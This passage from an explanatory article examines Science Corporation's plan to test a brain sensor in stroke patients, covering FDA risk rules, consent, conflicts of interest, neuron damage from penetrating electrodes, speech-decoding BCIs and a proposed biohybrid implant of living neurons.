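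Brief tests of this kind have several precedents. MedTech Dive reports that surgeons at West Virginia University temporarily placed Precision's film on a patient's brain in April 2023 while removing a tumour. The University of Pennsylvania's IRB approved the later study by Borges and colleagues, in which the film recorded for less than half an hour. Paradromics' 2025 test at Michigan was more invasive because its electrodes pierce the brain, but the team also removed the device during the same operation.

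These cases make it easier to believe that a board would approve Science's test. They don't prove that a board would class the risk as non-significant, because significant-risk studies need a board's approval too, along with the FDA's. The cases also involved planned operations on people who were much less ill than someone with a swelling brain.

Science's chip can also be compared with ordinary surface electrodes, the strips and grids that neurosurgeons already lay on the cortex to guide operations. The FDA has cleared some of these products for that purpose, including *Dixi Medical Intraoperative Subdural Electrodes (Strips and Grids)*. Science's claim of no significant risk for a brief placement would seem reasonable if animal and bench tests showed that its chip is about as gentle, sterile and electrically safe as one of these products. The company hasn't published such tests for the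 520-electrode sensor.

### If the sensor stays in

If the surgeon closes the scalp over the chip, the patient will have an experimental device in their head while their brain, unprotected by bone, swells, shifts and then shrinks back. The chip could move or press into the tissue. If it needs a wire, bacteria could enter and spinal fluid could leak out along the wire. If it is wireless, it has to carry or receive power, which makes heat a concern for days instead of minutes.

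Stroke patients also need repeated brain scans. Metal and electronics can distort the images or heat up in an MRI scanner, so doctors would have to know beforehand whether the chip is safe to scan. If it isn't, a patient could be unable to get a scan they need.

A surgeon would then have to remove the sensor, and an extra operation just to do that would weaken the argument that the patient was having surgery anyway. The surgeon could instead remove it during the cranioplasty, but this often happens more than a month after the craniectomy. If the plan from the start was to leave the sensor in that long, it would meet the legal definition of an implant. The surgeon might also have to reopen healed layers that a cranioplasty would normally leave alone.

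If the chip stayed in for only a few days, it would not automatically count as an implant, but the catch-all condition would still apply. It would be hard to argue that a chip under the scalp of a critically ill patient has no potential to cause serious harm, particularly when the FDA lists implanted pressure monitors as examples of significant-risk devices. If the chip stayed in for 30 days or more, the argument seems almost certain to fail.

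Other companies have gone to the FDA before leaving their devices in patients. Precision obtained clearance for its film to stay on the brain for up to 30 days after surgery. Mount Sinai says its physicians were the first to use the film this way, in a 38-year-old woman with a large tumour over the areas that control movement and touch. WVU Medicine's *WVU Rockefeller Neuroscience Institute, Precision Neuroscience expand partnership* describes the same progression at WVU, from short tests during operations to an extended study.

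Paradromics followed its brief test with a formal trial. It received an FDA exemption in late 2025, according to The Next Web. A University of Michigan team has since implanted the company's wireless device in a person who has difficulty speaking, according to Fromson's *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface*.

Studies of longer-term implants in stroke patients have gone to the FDA as well. *Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis* describes a trial, under both an FDA exemption and IRB approval, in which a man received penetrating electrodes that could stay in for up to three months. Neurotech Reports describes a Seattle trial, also under an FDA exemption, in which an implant from the German company CorTec stimulates the cortex to help stroke patients regain arm movement. Both devices do more than Science's sensor would,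 so the comparisons are imperfect, but there is no obvious precedent among BCI companies for leaving a new chip on the brain with only an IRB's permission.

The FDA's 2021 guidance on brain implants, *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation*, isn't binding and covers devices for a different group of patients. It doesn't settle how the agency would classify a brief recording test.

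The company probably plans to remove the sensor during the operation, because its legal position makes much more sense if it does. The main evidence against this is that TechCrunch describes the sensor as "implanted inside the skull". But journalists often use "implanted" loosely, and Paradromics' brief test was also described that way.

### What could injured cortex show?

Recordings from injured cortex are harder to interpret than those from healthy cortex. Dead tissue produces almost no signal, so a flat line could mean the chip has failed or the cortex beneath it has died. The team could reduce this doubt by laying an ordinary electrode strip beside the chip. If the strip picks up activity and the chip doesn't, the chip has probably failed.

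Injured cortex can also produce signals that healthy cortex rarely does. The most important are spreading depolarizations, waves in which neurons lose nearly all of the voltage difference across their membranes. Each wave moves across the cortex at a few millimetres a minute, and normal activity stops behind it. The neurons need a lot of energy to recover, which they may not get in tissue already short of blood, so repeated waves can enlarge the area of dead tissue.

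Researchers have already recorded these waves in the kind of patient Science has in mind. Dohmen and colleagues (2008), in *Spreading Depolarizations Occur in Human Ischemic Stroke with High Incidence*, studied 16 people with large, swelling strokes. Surgeons placed electrode strips on the cortex during the craniectomy and left them in place, and the strips recorded waves in most patients over the following days.

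A chip with 520 electrodes could trace a wave's shape and direction much more finely than a strip with a few contacts. At 3 millimetres a minute, a wave would take a little under three minutes to cross an 8-millimetre chip. The voltage change is large, often several thousand microvolts, but very slow, and many amplifiers filter out slow changes. Science hasn't published whether its electronics can record them.

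The Neurocritical Care Society's *Brain-Computer Interfaces in Neurocritical Care* (2024) describes growing interest in using high-resolution surface arrays to monitor patients after a stroke, bleed or head injury, partly because of these waves. Günel told TechCrunch that early versions of the device might warn carers about seizures in people with brain tumours, or gently stimulate damaged tissue to help it heal. The first sensor only records, so it couldn't stimulate tissue.

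A brief test would be unlikely to show any of this. If a patient has one wave every ten hours on average, a 20-minute recording has only about a 3% chance of catching the start of one. Monitoring injured cortex properly would take days, so the sensor would have to stay in. The most useful study of stroke patients would therefore be the hardest to run without FDA approval.

### Who can consent?

Someone with a large, swelling stroke is often drowsy or unconscious. If the stroke is in the half of the brain that handles language, even an alert patient may be unable to understand an explanation or reply. US rules allow a legally authorised representative, usually a close relative, to consent for such patients.

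That relative may have only a few hours to decide about the craniectomy, weighing a high chance of death against a high chance of severe disability. A researcher would then ask about an experimental chip, and the relative might believe that it could help the patient or that refusing would annoy the surgeon. Conditions were much better for Precision's Parkinson's and tremor patients, whose consent Borges and colleagues obtained one to two weeks before the operation and again on the morning of surgery.

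The emergency alone wouldn't allow Science to skip consent. US law has an exception to consent for some emergency research, but according to the eCFR, any device study using it needs an FDA application, whatever the level of risk. The exception also requires a prospect of direct benefit to the participants, and a short recording offers them none.

The most difficult ethical rule for Science is in the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an influential code for medical research. The rule allows people who can't consent to join a study that is unlikely to benefit them only if the research aims to help the group they belong to, can't be done with people who can consent, and involves only minimal risk and burden.

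A brief test of whether the chip works would seem to fail the second condition, because Precision's studies have shown that people who can consent are willing to take part in such tests, and recordings from awake patients are more informative. A study of spreading depolarizations after stroke would have a much better reason to include people who can't consent, but it would need the longer stay and would have more trouble meeting the condition on risk. "Non-significant risk" is a looser standard than "minimal risk", so a board that accepts the company's legal argument would still have to decide whether the test is ethical.

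The declaration isn't US law, and a board could approve the study anyway. Still, Science could avoid most of the problem simply by starting with people having planned surgery for tumours or epilepsy. Those operations wouldn't provide the very large opening that a craniectomy does, but a pea-sized chip doesn't need it.

### The case for research inside the skull

There are good reasons to allow experiments like this one. Animal brains differ from human brains in size, folding and thickness, so at some point a company has to test its sensor on a person. Testing it during an operation the patient needs is far safer than opening a healthy person's skull. It is also better to discover a fault in a bare chip during a 20-minute test than in a chip whose living neurons have already grown into someone's brain.

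Much of what scientists know about single neurons in the human brain comes from patients who let researchers record their brain activity during treatment. Some of these patients value the chance to contribute, even though the research doesn't benefit them medically.

*Ethical commitments, principles, and practices guiding intracranial neuroscientific research in humans* (Feinsinger, Pouratian and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers who do this work, proposes two basic commitments, to protect the integrity of clinical care and to ensure that participation is voluntary. In Science's case, the first commitment means that nobody should perform a craniectomy, or enlarge or move the opening, to suit the chip. It also means agreeing on a time limit beforehand and abandoning the recording if the patient's condition worsens.

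*Travelling spindles create necessary conditions for spike-timing-dependent plasticity in humans* reports on four people with epilepsy who had penetrating research electrodes while doctors searched for the source of their seizures. To protect the patients, the researchers put the electrodes only in tissue they strongly expected the surgeon to remove later, and in all four patients the surgeon did remove it.

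There is no exact equivalent in a craniectomy, because the surgeon usually leaves the brain tissue in place. The closest option would be to lay the chip on cortex that has clearly died, where it could do little further harm. But the sensor would have almost nothing to record there.

The commitment to voluntary participation is harder to meet when a relative decides for the patient. A researcher who isn't treating the patient could ask the relative for consent after the family has decided about surgery. If the patient recovers enough to understand, the team could explain what happened and let them withdraw their data, though this couldn't undo the sensor's placement.

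### The surgeon who also works for the company

Günel would be responsible for the patient's care while holding a post at the company that needs the test to succeed. He also told TechCrunch that the idea of a biological interface is "genius". His position and enthusiasm could influence small judgements, such as whether a borderline patient is suitable, whether to keep recording for another five minutes, or whether a later seizure was related to the chip. Neither suggests that he would put a patient at risk on purpose.

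The size of his financial interest is not public. TechCrunch calls him a scientific adviser, while Hodak gives his title as medical director, which implies a larger role. Neither account mentions pay or shares. A fixed fee would be less of a concern than shares that could rise if the first placement succeeded.

FDA rules would do little about this conflict at the start. The full rules require the sponsor to collect financial information from each investigator, but the shorter list of duties for non-significant-risk studies does not. Even with a full application, the company doesn't send that information to the FDA until it later applies to sell the device, according to the eCFR. An FDA exemption would therefore not resolve the conflict by itself, and most of the responsibility falls on the IRB and the hospital.

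A surgeon with no tie to Science could decide whether the patient needs a craniectomy. Someone outside Günel's department could ask for consent, because Günel chairs neurosurgery at Yale and junior colleagues there may find it hard to object to his study. An independent doctor could watch the operation with the power to stop the recording, and outside reviewers could judge whether the chip caused any complications. The hospital could also have another surgeon place the sensor, so that Günel could still design the study but wouldn't have to choose between his patient's interests and his company's during the operation.

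## Why does the company want to replace electrodes that pierce the brain?

Max Hodak argues that penetrating electrodes kill too many neurons to be a good way of recording from millions of them. He is probably right about the electrodes most used in people so far. But the BCIs that have helped patients most have only a few hundred electrodes, and at that scale the benefits seem to outweigh the damage.

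### Hodak's argument

In his essay for Science Corporation, Hodak writes that an electrode on the brain's surface is too far from most neurons to sense their spikes. An electrode that records single neurons therefore has to go into the tissue, and anything inserted there destroys some of it. To record more neurons, a surgeon has to insert more hardware, which kills more cells.

The "butcher number" is the number of neurons an electrode kills for each neuron it records. Hodak gives the example of destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000, a butcher number of 10. He accepts that this might be "perfectly justified" for someone with a serious injury. He objects to the damage at larger scales, because his ideal device would communicate with hundreds of thousands or millions of individual neurons.

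At the same ratio, recording a million neurons would kill ten million. That is only about 0.06% of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex, but the losses would be concentrated in the region the patient needs the device to read. If a cubic millimetre of cortex holds about 25,000 neurons, ten million fill 400 cubic millimetres. In cortex 2.5 millimetres thick, that is a patch of 160 square millimetres, nearly four times the area that became active for the shoulder in one of the patients who received Precision's film. The dead cells would be scattered among survivors, so no patch would die completely.

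Nobody knows how much loss the brain can tolerate. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) assumes, as a first guess, that a device should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume. Hodak's million-neuron example would displace about 0.03% of a human brain, well within that limit. But a limit for the whole brain isn't much use for judging a device that sits in one small part of it.

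### How many neurons do real electrodes kill?

Hodak's ratio of 10 is only an illustration. The estimates that Kaszás and colleagues collected range from under 2 to more than 2,000, depending on the electrode.

The standard penetrating device in human research is the Utah array, a small silicon plate with stiff needles that each record at the tip. For four arrays used in people, the review gives butcher numbers (neurons killed for each one recorded) of about 188 to 290. One of them had 96 electrodes, recorded 80 neurons and killed an estimated 23,040. By this measure, Hodak's example greatly understates the damage from the older technology. At that array's ratio of 288, recording a million neurons would kill 288 million, or 1.8% of the whole cortex.

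Newer probes do much better because they have many recording sites along one thin shaft. Two probes with 384 sites each, also tested in people, had butcher numbers of 8.7 and 6.5. Carbon fibres a few thousandths of a millimetre wide scored between 1.6 and 4.3.

Nobody counted the dead cells, so these figures are calculated estimates. The 23,040 comes from multiplying the number of needles (96) by the cross-section of each (6,400 square micrometres), their length in the tissue (1.5 millimetres), and an assumed density of 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. This assumes that the needles kill every neuron in their path and harm no others. The true number could be lower, because tissue can move aside, or higher, because cells near the needle can die later.

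*Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* reports neuron counts around fibres 6.8 micrometres wide implanted in rats' motor cortex. The researchers reconstructed the surrounding tissue in three dimensions. The density of neurons was 18% lower than in the opposite half of the brain, and the remaining neurons looked stretched. But the nearest neuron was on average 17.2 micrometres from the fibre, compared with 16.2 micrometres for simulated fibres in the untouched half. So a very thin electrode can stay close to living neurons, at least in rats.

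Soft materials don't automatically solve the problem, since a flexible probe needs something stiff to push it in. One flexible probe in the review recorded 14 neurons, while an estimated 30,513 were lost, more than 2,000 for each neuron recorded.

Hodak's argument might suggest that damage grows in proportion to the number of channels, but it therefore doesn't have to, because an engineer can add recording sites to a shaft without making it much wider. However, each shaft can only record neurons close to it, so recording many more neurons still requires more shafts. The better-performing of the two 384-site probes recorded 202 neurons. Recording a million would take about 5,000 such probes and kill 8.7 million cells, close to Hodak's figure. The best of the carbon fibres would kill only about 1.6 million, but the surgeon would have to insert some 865,000 of them, each with its own connection.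 The surgery and wiring then look like bigger obstacles than the cell loss.

Piercing electrodes are also hard to pack closely together. The needles of a Utah array are 0.4 millimetres apart and take up about 4% of the tissue they span. At half that spacing they would take up 16%, and at a quarter of it 64%. Getting many more channels from the same patch of cortex would require much thinner needles, but Hodak notes that electrodes stop working well if they become too small.

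### What happens around an inserted electrode

*Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the damage continues after the electrode has stopped moving. Even a surgeon who avoids every visible blood vessel will tear some of the cortex's capillaries. This breaks the blood-brain barrier, the lining that normally keeps most of the blood's contents out of brain tissue. Blood proteins stick to the electrode within seconds to minutes.

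Microglia, the brain's immune cells, become active within minutes and start moving towards the electrode within 12 to 24 hours. They release chemicals that activate astrocytes, star-shaped cells that normally support neurons. The astrocytes swell and multiply, and over the following weeks these cells form a dense scar around the electrode.

The scar weakens the signal by separating the electrode from the neurons. A scar that pushed a neuron from 50 to 100 micrometres away would halve the voltage recorded from it under the simple formula for voltage and distance, and a real neuron's signal would fade faster. Some nearby neurons may also die. *Longitudinal multimodal assessment of neurodegeneration and vascular remodeling* links neuron loss and blood vessel changes around silicon electrodes to a decline in the electrodes' signals, but the correlation doesn't show which came first.

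The brain also moves with every breath and heartbeat, so it keeps rubbing against a stiff electrode, which mostly stays still. Neuralink uses thin, flexible threads partly to avoid this. But its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who received the implant in January 2024, said that about 85% of the threads had come out because his brain shifted roughly three times as far as the company expected. Neuralink changed the surgery for its second participant, who reportedly had no such problem.

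Surgeons can reduce the initial injury by inserting probes slowly. *Slow insertion of silicon probes improves the quality of acute neuronal recordings* compared speeds of 0.002 and 1 millimetre per second, with four insertions at each. More neurons survived close to the probe after the slow insertions, which matters because researchers can most easily tell neurons apart within about 50 micrometres of it. At the slow speed, a probe takes more than 12 minutes to go 1.5 millimetres deep, which is practical for one probe but not for 5,000 inserted one after another.

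Engineers have also tried softer materials and coatings that release anti-inflammatory drugs. According to Yao and colleagues, there is strong evidence that the scar harms recordings, but the evidence that calming the reaction makes recordings last longer is mostly correlational.

### How long do the signals last?

Penetrating electrodes usually lose signal over time, but at very different rates. *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* reports that, in earlier work on people and other primates, electrodes in the motor cortex could record reliably for more than six years if the hardware didn't fail, though signals typically deteriorated. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* reports that the working life of Utah arrays also differs greatly from one monkey to the next.

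*Histological Confirmation of Myelinated Neural Filaments* cites much worse published results, which show an 85% loss of signal over three years. The paper argues for a rival design, a glass cone that brain tissue grows into, and a high figure for signal loss helps its case.

The best recent evidence is much more encouraging. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the UC Davis patient with ALS who speaks through his implant, which has four Utah arrays of 64 electrodes each. Over 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes more than 19 months after surgery. The pattern of activity during speech also stayed fairly similar over that time, except on one array that responded little to speech in the first place.

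These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Card and colleagues counted an electrode as working if it picked up at least two spikes a second from any nearby neurons. An electrode could lose its closest neuron and still pass this test by picking up more distant ones, but fail a stricter test that requires a clearly separate signal from one cell. Nineteen months is also much shorter than six years, and a young person with paralysis might need the electrodes to work for about fifty.

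Electrodes that don't pierce the brain can lose signal too. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a person with ALS whose electrodes lay on the brain's surface. The signal fell steeply in the first year and more slowly after that. The difference in signal between resting and trying to move stayed clear for five years, then faded to almost nothing by the start of the eighth year. ALS kills neurons in the motor cortex, so the disease may have caused some of the decline, and replacing penetrating electrodes wouldn't prevent that kind of loss.

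### What penetrating implants can do now

The man in the UC Davis study is the strongest evidence that piercing electrodes are still worth pursuing. Over nearly two years, he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, communicating 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. With either of his alternatives, a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter, he communicated at under 7 words per minute.

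If his needles are as wide as those in the butcher-number estimates, they take up the space of about 61,000 neurons, or one in every 260,000 in the cortex. He seems unlikely to regret the exchange, and Hodak concedes the point in cases like his.

The system has drawbacks. Wires pass through the man's skin to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day. The study also has only one participant, so the wider BrainGate trial, to which he belongs, gives a better idea of how long people keep such implants. Its first 14 participants had them for an average of 872 days, according to *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*.

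In November 2026, the UC Davis researchers were about to present a system that turns brain signals directly into a voice, without producing text first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a 46-year-old man whose decoded speech was intelligible and a 58-year-old trained singer who could sing a musical scale. According to an AI-generated summary attached to the article, word intelligibility was 94%, but this figure came from a reanalysis and experts still wanted real-time tests.

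In March 2022, Stanford surgeons placed four sensors in the brain of Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS. After four months of training, the system turned her attempted speech into text at 62 words per minute, more than three times the previous record for a BCI, as Stanford Medicine (2023) reports. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, has decoded speech and upper-body gestures together to control an avatar, according to NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026).

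Companies are trying to turn this research into products that have no wires through the skin. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. The company had implanted it in more than 30 people by November 2026, when the FDA allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to seek permission to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that people with ALS may be eligible, but that Neuralink's announcement didn't give the number of participants or the trial's length.

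Paradromics is further behind. Its first long-term participant, a Michigan woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, received the 421-electrode implant in June 2026. By September she could choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone, according to Paradromics (2026). The company quotes two sentences that its system decoded perfectly, but companies tend to quote their successes, and it gives no overall accuracy or speed. Fromson reports that the trial will follow her for six years, which should provide much more evidence of how well the electrodes last.

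Synchron avoids piercing the brain by threading a mesh tube, the Stentrode, into a large vein between the brain's two halves. This kills few if any neurons, but the electrodes sit behind the vein's wall, too far away to record single cells. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports on five people with paralysis who each received a Stentrode with 16 electrodes. For a year, their signals during attempted movement remained different from those at rest. That difference can work as a click, which is useful for controlling a computer but much slower than decoded speech. Surface arrays like Precision's also do less damage than piercing electrodes but record less detail, though they get closer to the neurons than the Stentrode and have many more electrodes.

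### How software turns spikes into words

None of these speech systems would work without machine learning. The decoder in the UC Davis study works roughly like this:

1. For each of the 256 electrodes, the computer counts spikes and measures the signal's power at the frequencies typical of spikes. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate how likely it is that the man is trying to make each of the 39 basic sounds of American English, or no sound.
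3. A language model searches for the most plausible sequence of words that fits those sounds, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
4. When he finishes, a larger language model compares the best candidate sentences and the system chooses one.

The language model matters because the brain signals are often ambiguous. The system in effect multiplies how well a word fits the signals by how likely the word is in context. Suppose the signals favour "bat" over "pat" by 60 to 40, but "pat" is 20 times as likely after "he gave the dog a". The combined odds then favour "pat" by 800 (40 × 20) to 60, a probability of about 93%.

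This can go wrong when someone says something unusual, because the software is more likely to choose ordinary sentences. It can also produce grammatical sentences that make no sense. One sentence from the man's everyday use came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated mostly correct.

Decoders also have to handle signals that drift from day to day. The UC Davis system keeps retraining itself in the background on new sentences, so the man rarely has to stop and recalibrate it. Such software can keep ageing electrodes useful for longer. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* argued in 2017 that a decoder can depend less on any single electrode that fails if it takes account of how a whole group of neurons normally changes its activity over time.

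Cursor control is simpler. The man imagines moving his hand, and a decoder estimates the direction and speed he intends. When the team replaced a linear formula with a neural network, the time he spent calibrating the cursor fell from about 17 minutes a day to 9, and he controlled it at least as well.

### Better software or more channels?

Most of the recent progress in speech BCIs seems to have come from things other than extra channels. For example, the UC Davis man's BCI became more accurate with the same electrodes. In 2024, UC Davis' *Brain-Computer Interface Allows Man With ALS to 'Speak'* reported accuracy of up to 97%. By 2026 it had reached 99.2% when he copied sentences from a screen, which reduced errors from about 30 words in 1,000 to 8.

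Better software may not account for all of the improvement. By 2026 the researchers had far more of his speech to train the decoder on, and he had practiced much more. They also didn't run a formal comparison when they switched to a newer type of neural network, so its contribution is unclear.

Some improvements came from changes in how the system was used, not from software or channels. The man's speed rose from about 30 to over 50 words per minute when he stopped trying to make sounds and began mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. His daily use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours after a change to the study's FDA exemption let his carers connect the system without a researcher.

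Where the electrodes sit also matters. One of his four arrays responded only weakly to speech, though it worked well for controlling the cursor. Adding 64 electrodes in a better spot might have helped his speech more than adding several hundred in a worse one.

Decoding still has plenty of room to improve, and more channels might help. In everyday use, only 53% of the man's sentences, which averaged 10.7 words, came out completely right the first time. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.2% per word would make about 92% of such sentences perfect, while 53% implies an accuracy of only about 94% per word. The comparison is a little unfair because he rated himself strictly and used older decoders for most of that time, but free conversation is clearly harder to decode than a copying test.

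More electrodes would give the decoder more data. If each one recorded an equally strong signal with independent noise, the noise in their average would fall with the square root of their number, so going from 256 to 1,024 electrodes would halve it. Real electrodes share some of their noise and often record overlapping information, so the gain would probably be smaller. Extra channels may matter more for decoding pitch, singing or the movements of a whole hand, where a language model can't make up for missing information by predicting the next word.

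Neuralink and Paradromics could provide better evidence by reporting their participants' accuracy on the same copying test, with the same vocabulary. Researchers could also switch off random groups of electrodes in one person and measure how much accuracy falls as more are switched off. If accuracy barely changes between 128 and 256 electrodes, thousands more would be hard to justify for speech.

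Hodak's case for living neurons depends on uses that need a far richer connection to the brain than speech does. He has in mind one as rich as the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves, which no number of Utah arrays could plausibly provide. A few hundred electrodes are already enough for a patient who wants to talk to their family, so that patient would have reason to choose a biohybrid device only if it were safer, longer-lasting or easier to live with.

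## How is the device with living neurons meant to work?

The biohybrid device would hold neurons in thousands of tiny wells, each with a light to make its neuron fire and an electrode to detect when it does. The neurons would grow fibres into the cortex and form synapses there, so no electronics would have to enter the brain. Researchers have built several of the parts separately, but *Transforming healthcare through in-body bioelectronic systems* (Ceto, Elshove and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has published data from the full device.

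### What the device would contain

The neurons would come from stem cells, which can develop into other types of cell. The company edits the stem cells' genes, turns them into neurons and loads them into the electronics before surgery, so each neuron is already next to its electrode when the device leaves the laboratory. The cell bodies then stay in the device, and only the axons and dendrites grow out.

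*Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior* describes a scaffold that Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues tested in mice for the company. That scaffold is the best guide to the device's dimensions. Each microwell, a pit about as wide as a cell body, is 10 micrometres across and 15 micrometres deep. The wells form a honeycomb with their centres 15 micrometres apart, so a 5-millimetre square holds about 118,000 of them. To fill the wells, the team pipetted a suspension of neurons onto the scaffold and spun it in a centrifuge. About 77% of the wells held a cell the next day, which gives roughly 90,000 neurons per implant.

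That scaffold had no electrodes or lights of its own. The team attached it to a glass window and shone light through the glass from an optical fibre, which can't target individual cells. In the full design, each neuron would sit between a recording electrode and a microLED, a light source about the size of the cell.

The fibres also have to get through the pia, a thin membrane on the brain's surface that normally keeps cells out. In the mice they did, though most stayed in the upper part of the cortex.

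### How light makes a neuron fire

Neurons in the brain don't normally respond to light. In optogenetics, researchers give them the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein. Many of the opsins used for this come from algae, which rely on them to sense light.

The neuron makes the opsin protein and places it in its membrane. When the opsin absorbs light of the right colour, usually blue, it changes shape and opens a channel through the membrane. Positively charged atoms flow into the cell and raise its voltage. If enough channels open, the voltage passes the threshold and the neuron fires an ordinary spike. The channels close within milliseconds after the light goes off.

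Brown and colleagues used a harmless virus to carry the gene for an opsin called CheRiff into the neurons. They left the virus with the loaded scaffold overnight, then washed the scaffold before surgery to keep the virus out of the mouse's brain. So only the transplanted cells should carry the new gene, which is a big advantage of the biohybrid approach.

The alternative is to put the opsin into the brain's own neurons. Compound Semiconductor's *MicroLED-based device ‘speaks’ to the brain with light* describes a Northwestern University device that sits under the scalp and shines patterns of light through the skull to activate neurons across the cortex. It needs no graft, but a human version would need gene therapy on the patient's brain.

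The company could also stimulate its neurons with electric current, but current spreads to neighbouring cells, and a pulse strong enough to make a neuron fire usually swamps a nearby recording electrode for a short time. Light can also disturb an electrode, though generally less.

### Sending a signal into the brain

To write to the brain, the device would work like this:

1. The computer switches on the microLED next to one neuron for a few milliseconds.
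2. The neuron's opsins open and it fires a spike.
3. The spike travels along the axon into the cortex.
4. At the axon's synapses, the spike releases a chemical that slightly changes the voltage of the brain cells on the other side.
5. A brain cell that receives enough of this input at about the same time fires a spike of its own.

The last step, making a brain cell spike, will often take more than one device neuron. If each synapse raised the cell's voltage by 0.5 millivolts and the cell was 15 millivolts below its threshold, about 30 device neurons would have to fire together. Fewer would be enough if the cell was closer to firing. The computer might therefore have to work with groups of neurons, even if it can control each one separately.

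Living neurons, unlike electrodes, could deliver a particular chemical. Hodak suggests using some neurons that release dopamine, some that release acetylcholine and some that release glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory chemical. Treating Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses dopamine, would require axons to grow a long way from a device on the surface, because the region most short of dopamine lies centimetres below the top of the human brain.

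### Reading a signal from the brain

Reading runs in the opposite direction:

1. A brain cell fires, and its spike reaches a synapse on one of the device neuron's dendrites.
2. The device neuron's voltage rises slightly.
3. If enough inputs arrive together, the device neuron fires.
4. The electrode beside it detects the spike.
5. The computer records which neuron fired and when.

The electrode should get a strong signal because it is so close to the cell. Hodak argues that a strong signal allows smaller amplifiers that use less power. As a rule of thumb, an amplifier's noise falls with the square root of the power it uses, so allowing four times as much noise cuts the power needed to about a sixteenth.

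The computer couldn't identify which brain cells had made the device neuron fire, though, because a spike shows only that the total input from the neuron's synapses passed the threshold. Software would have to learn to interpret each neuron's activity, as it does for today's BCIs.

Boufidis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired electronics*, consider reading signals out (decoding) a significant challenge for interfaces that communicate through synapses, and sending signals in more straightforward. Science Corporation's published mouse test covers only sending signals in. Reading also requires the brain's cells to form new synapses on the device's dendrites, a different biological task from the device's axons forming synapses on brain cells.

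Neither direction would work straight away. Boufidis and colleagues say the cells in such devices can take weeks to months to mature and connect. A surgeon can check an ordinary electrode in the operating theatre, but would have to close the patient's head without knowing whether a biohybrid device would work.

### Does a billion synapses mean a billion channels?

Science Corporation says that a million embedded neurons could form a billion synapses with the brain. That is 1,000 synapses per neuron, which is reasonable because a neuron can have several thousand. But nobody has counted the synapses formed by one of its devices. Brown and colleagues think their neurons probably formed synapses in mice, but they couldn't rule out that the signal reached the brain in some other way.

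At the spacing of the published scaffold, a million wells would cover about 210 square millimetres, nearly one and a half times the area of Precision's film. They would take up about 3 cubic millimetres, which is still small but more than the "far less than a cubic millimeter" Hodak gives for a million neurons. His figure leaves out most of the scaffold. A million cell bodies 10 micrometres wide would have a volume of about half a cubic millimetre, not counting any gaps between them.

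The more important problem is that a neuron's synapses are not separate channels. When a device neuron fires, the same spike goes to all of its synapses, so the computer can't send a different message through each one. When the device is reading, a thousand synapses feed into one neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

Science Corporation defines channel count as the number of neurons or brain regions that a device can stimulate or record at once. By that definition, a million neurons provide at most a million channels, and they reach that number only if each neuron has its own light and electrode.

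Bits per second are a better measure of capacity than synapses. Suppose that a neuron fires five times a second on average, and that the timing of each spike matters to within 10 milliseconds. In each 10-millisecond window, the chance of a spike is p = 0.05, so the most information the window can carry is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) ≈ 0.29 bits

That comes to about 29 bits a second, whether the neuron has ten synapses or ten thousand. A million neurons could carry up to 29 million bits a second if they were independent and free of noise. Real devices carry far less. The Next Web reports that Paradromics claims over 200 bits a second for its implant, while the best mouse in Science Corporation's experiment reached 0.7 in a task where it only had to indicate whether a light had been on.

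The number of synapses helps determine how strongly the device and the brain can affect each other. A device neuron with five synapses would probably have little influence on the cortex, and Boufidis and colleagues treat the number of synapses as a basic limit on how much information can pass between the device and the brain. A billion synapses could connect the device strongly to many brain cells, but they would not provide a billion separate connections.

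### Why overlapping inputs reduce the information

A million neurons would carry less information than a million independent channels, because neighbouring neurons would receive much of the same input. If a device neuron's dendrites reach 100 micrometres in every direction, about 150 other wells in the scaffold are within their reach, and many of the neurons in those wells would connect to the same brain cells.

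A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that N neurons all report the same quantity, such as the speed of a hand, and that the noise in any two of them has a correlation of ρ. Averaging them is then only as good as averaging this many independent neurons:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.01 between neurons, 1,000 neurons are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only about 100.

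This is close to a worst case, because neurons in different parts of the chip would respond to different things, and good software can sometimes subtract noise that many neurons share. Brown and colleagues found that the activity of grafted neurons in three mice was not completely correlated, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many independent signals there were.

Overlapping connections also cause problems when the device sends information into the brain. If two device neurons connect to mostly the same brain cells, the brain may be unable to tell which one fired. The company could test this by stimulating different device neurons, first separately and then in combinations, and measuring how many patterns an animal can learn to distinguish. This would be a much better measure of the device's capacity than a count of its synapses.

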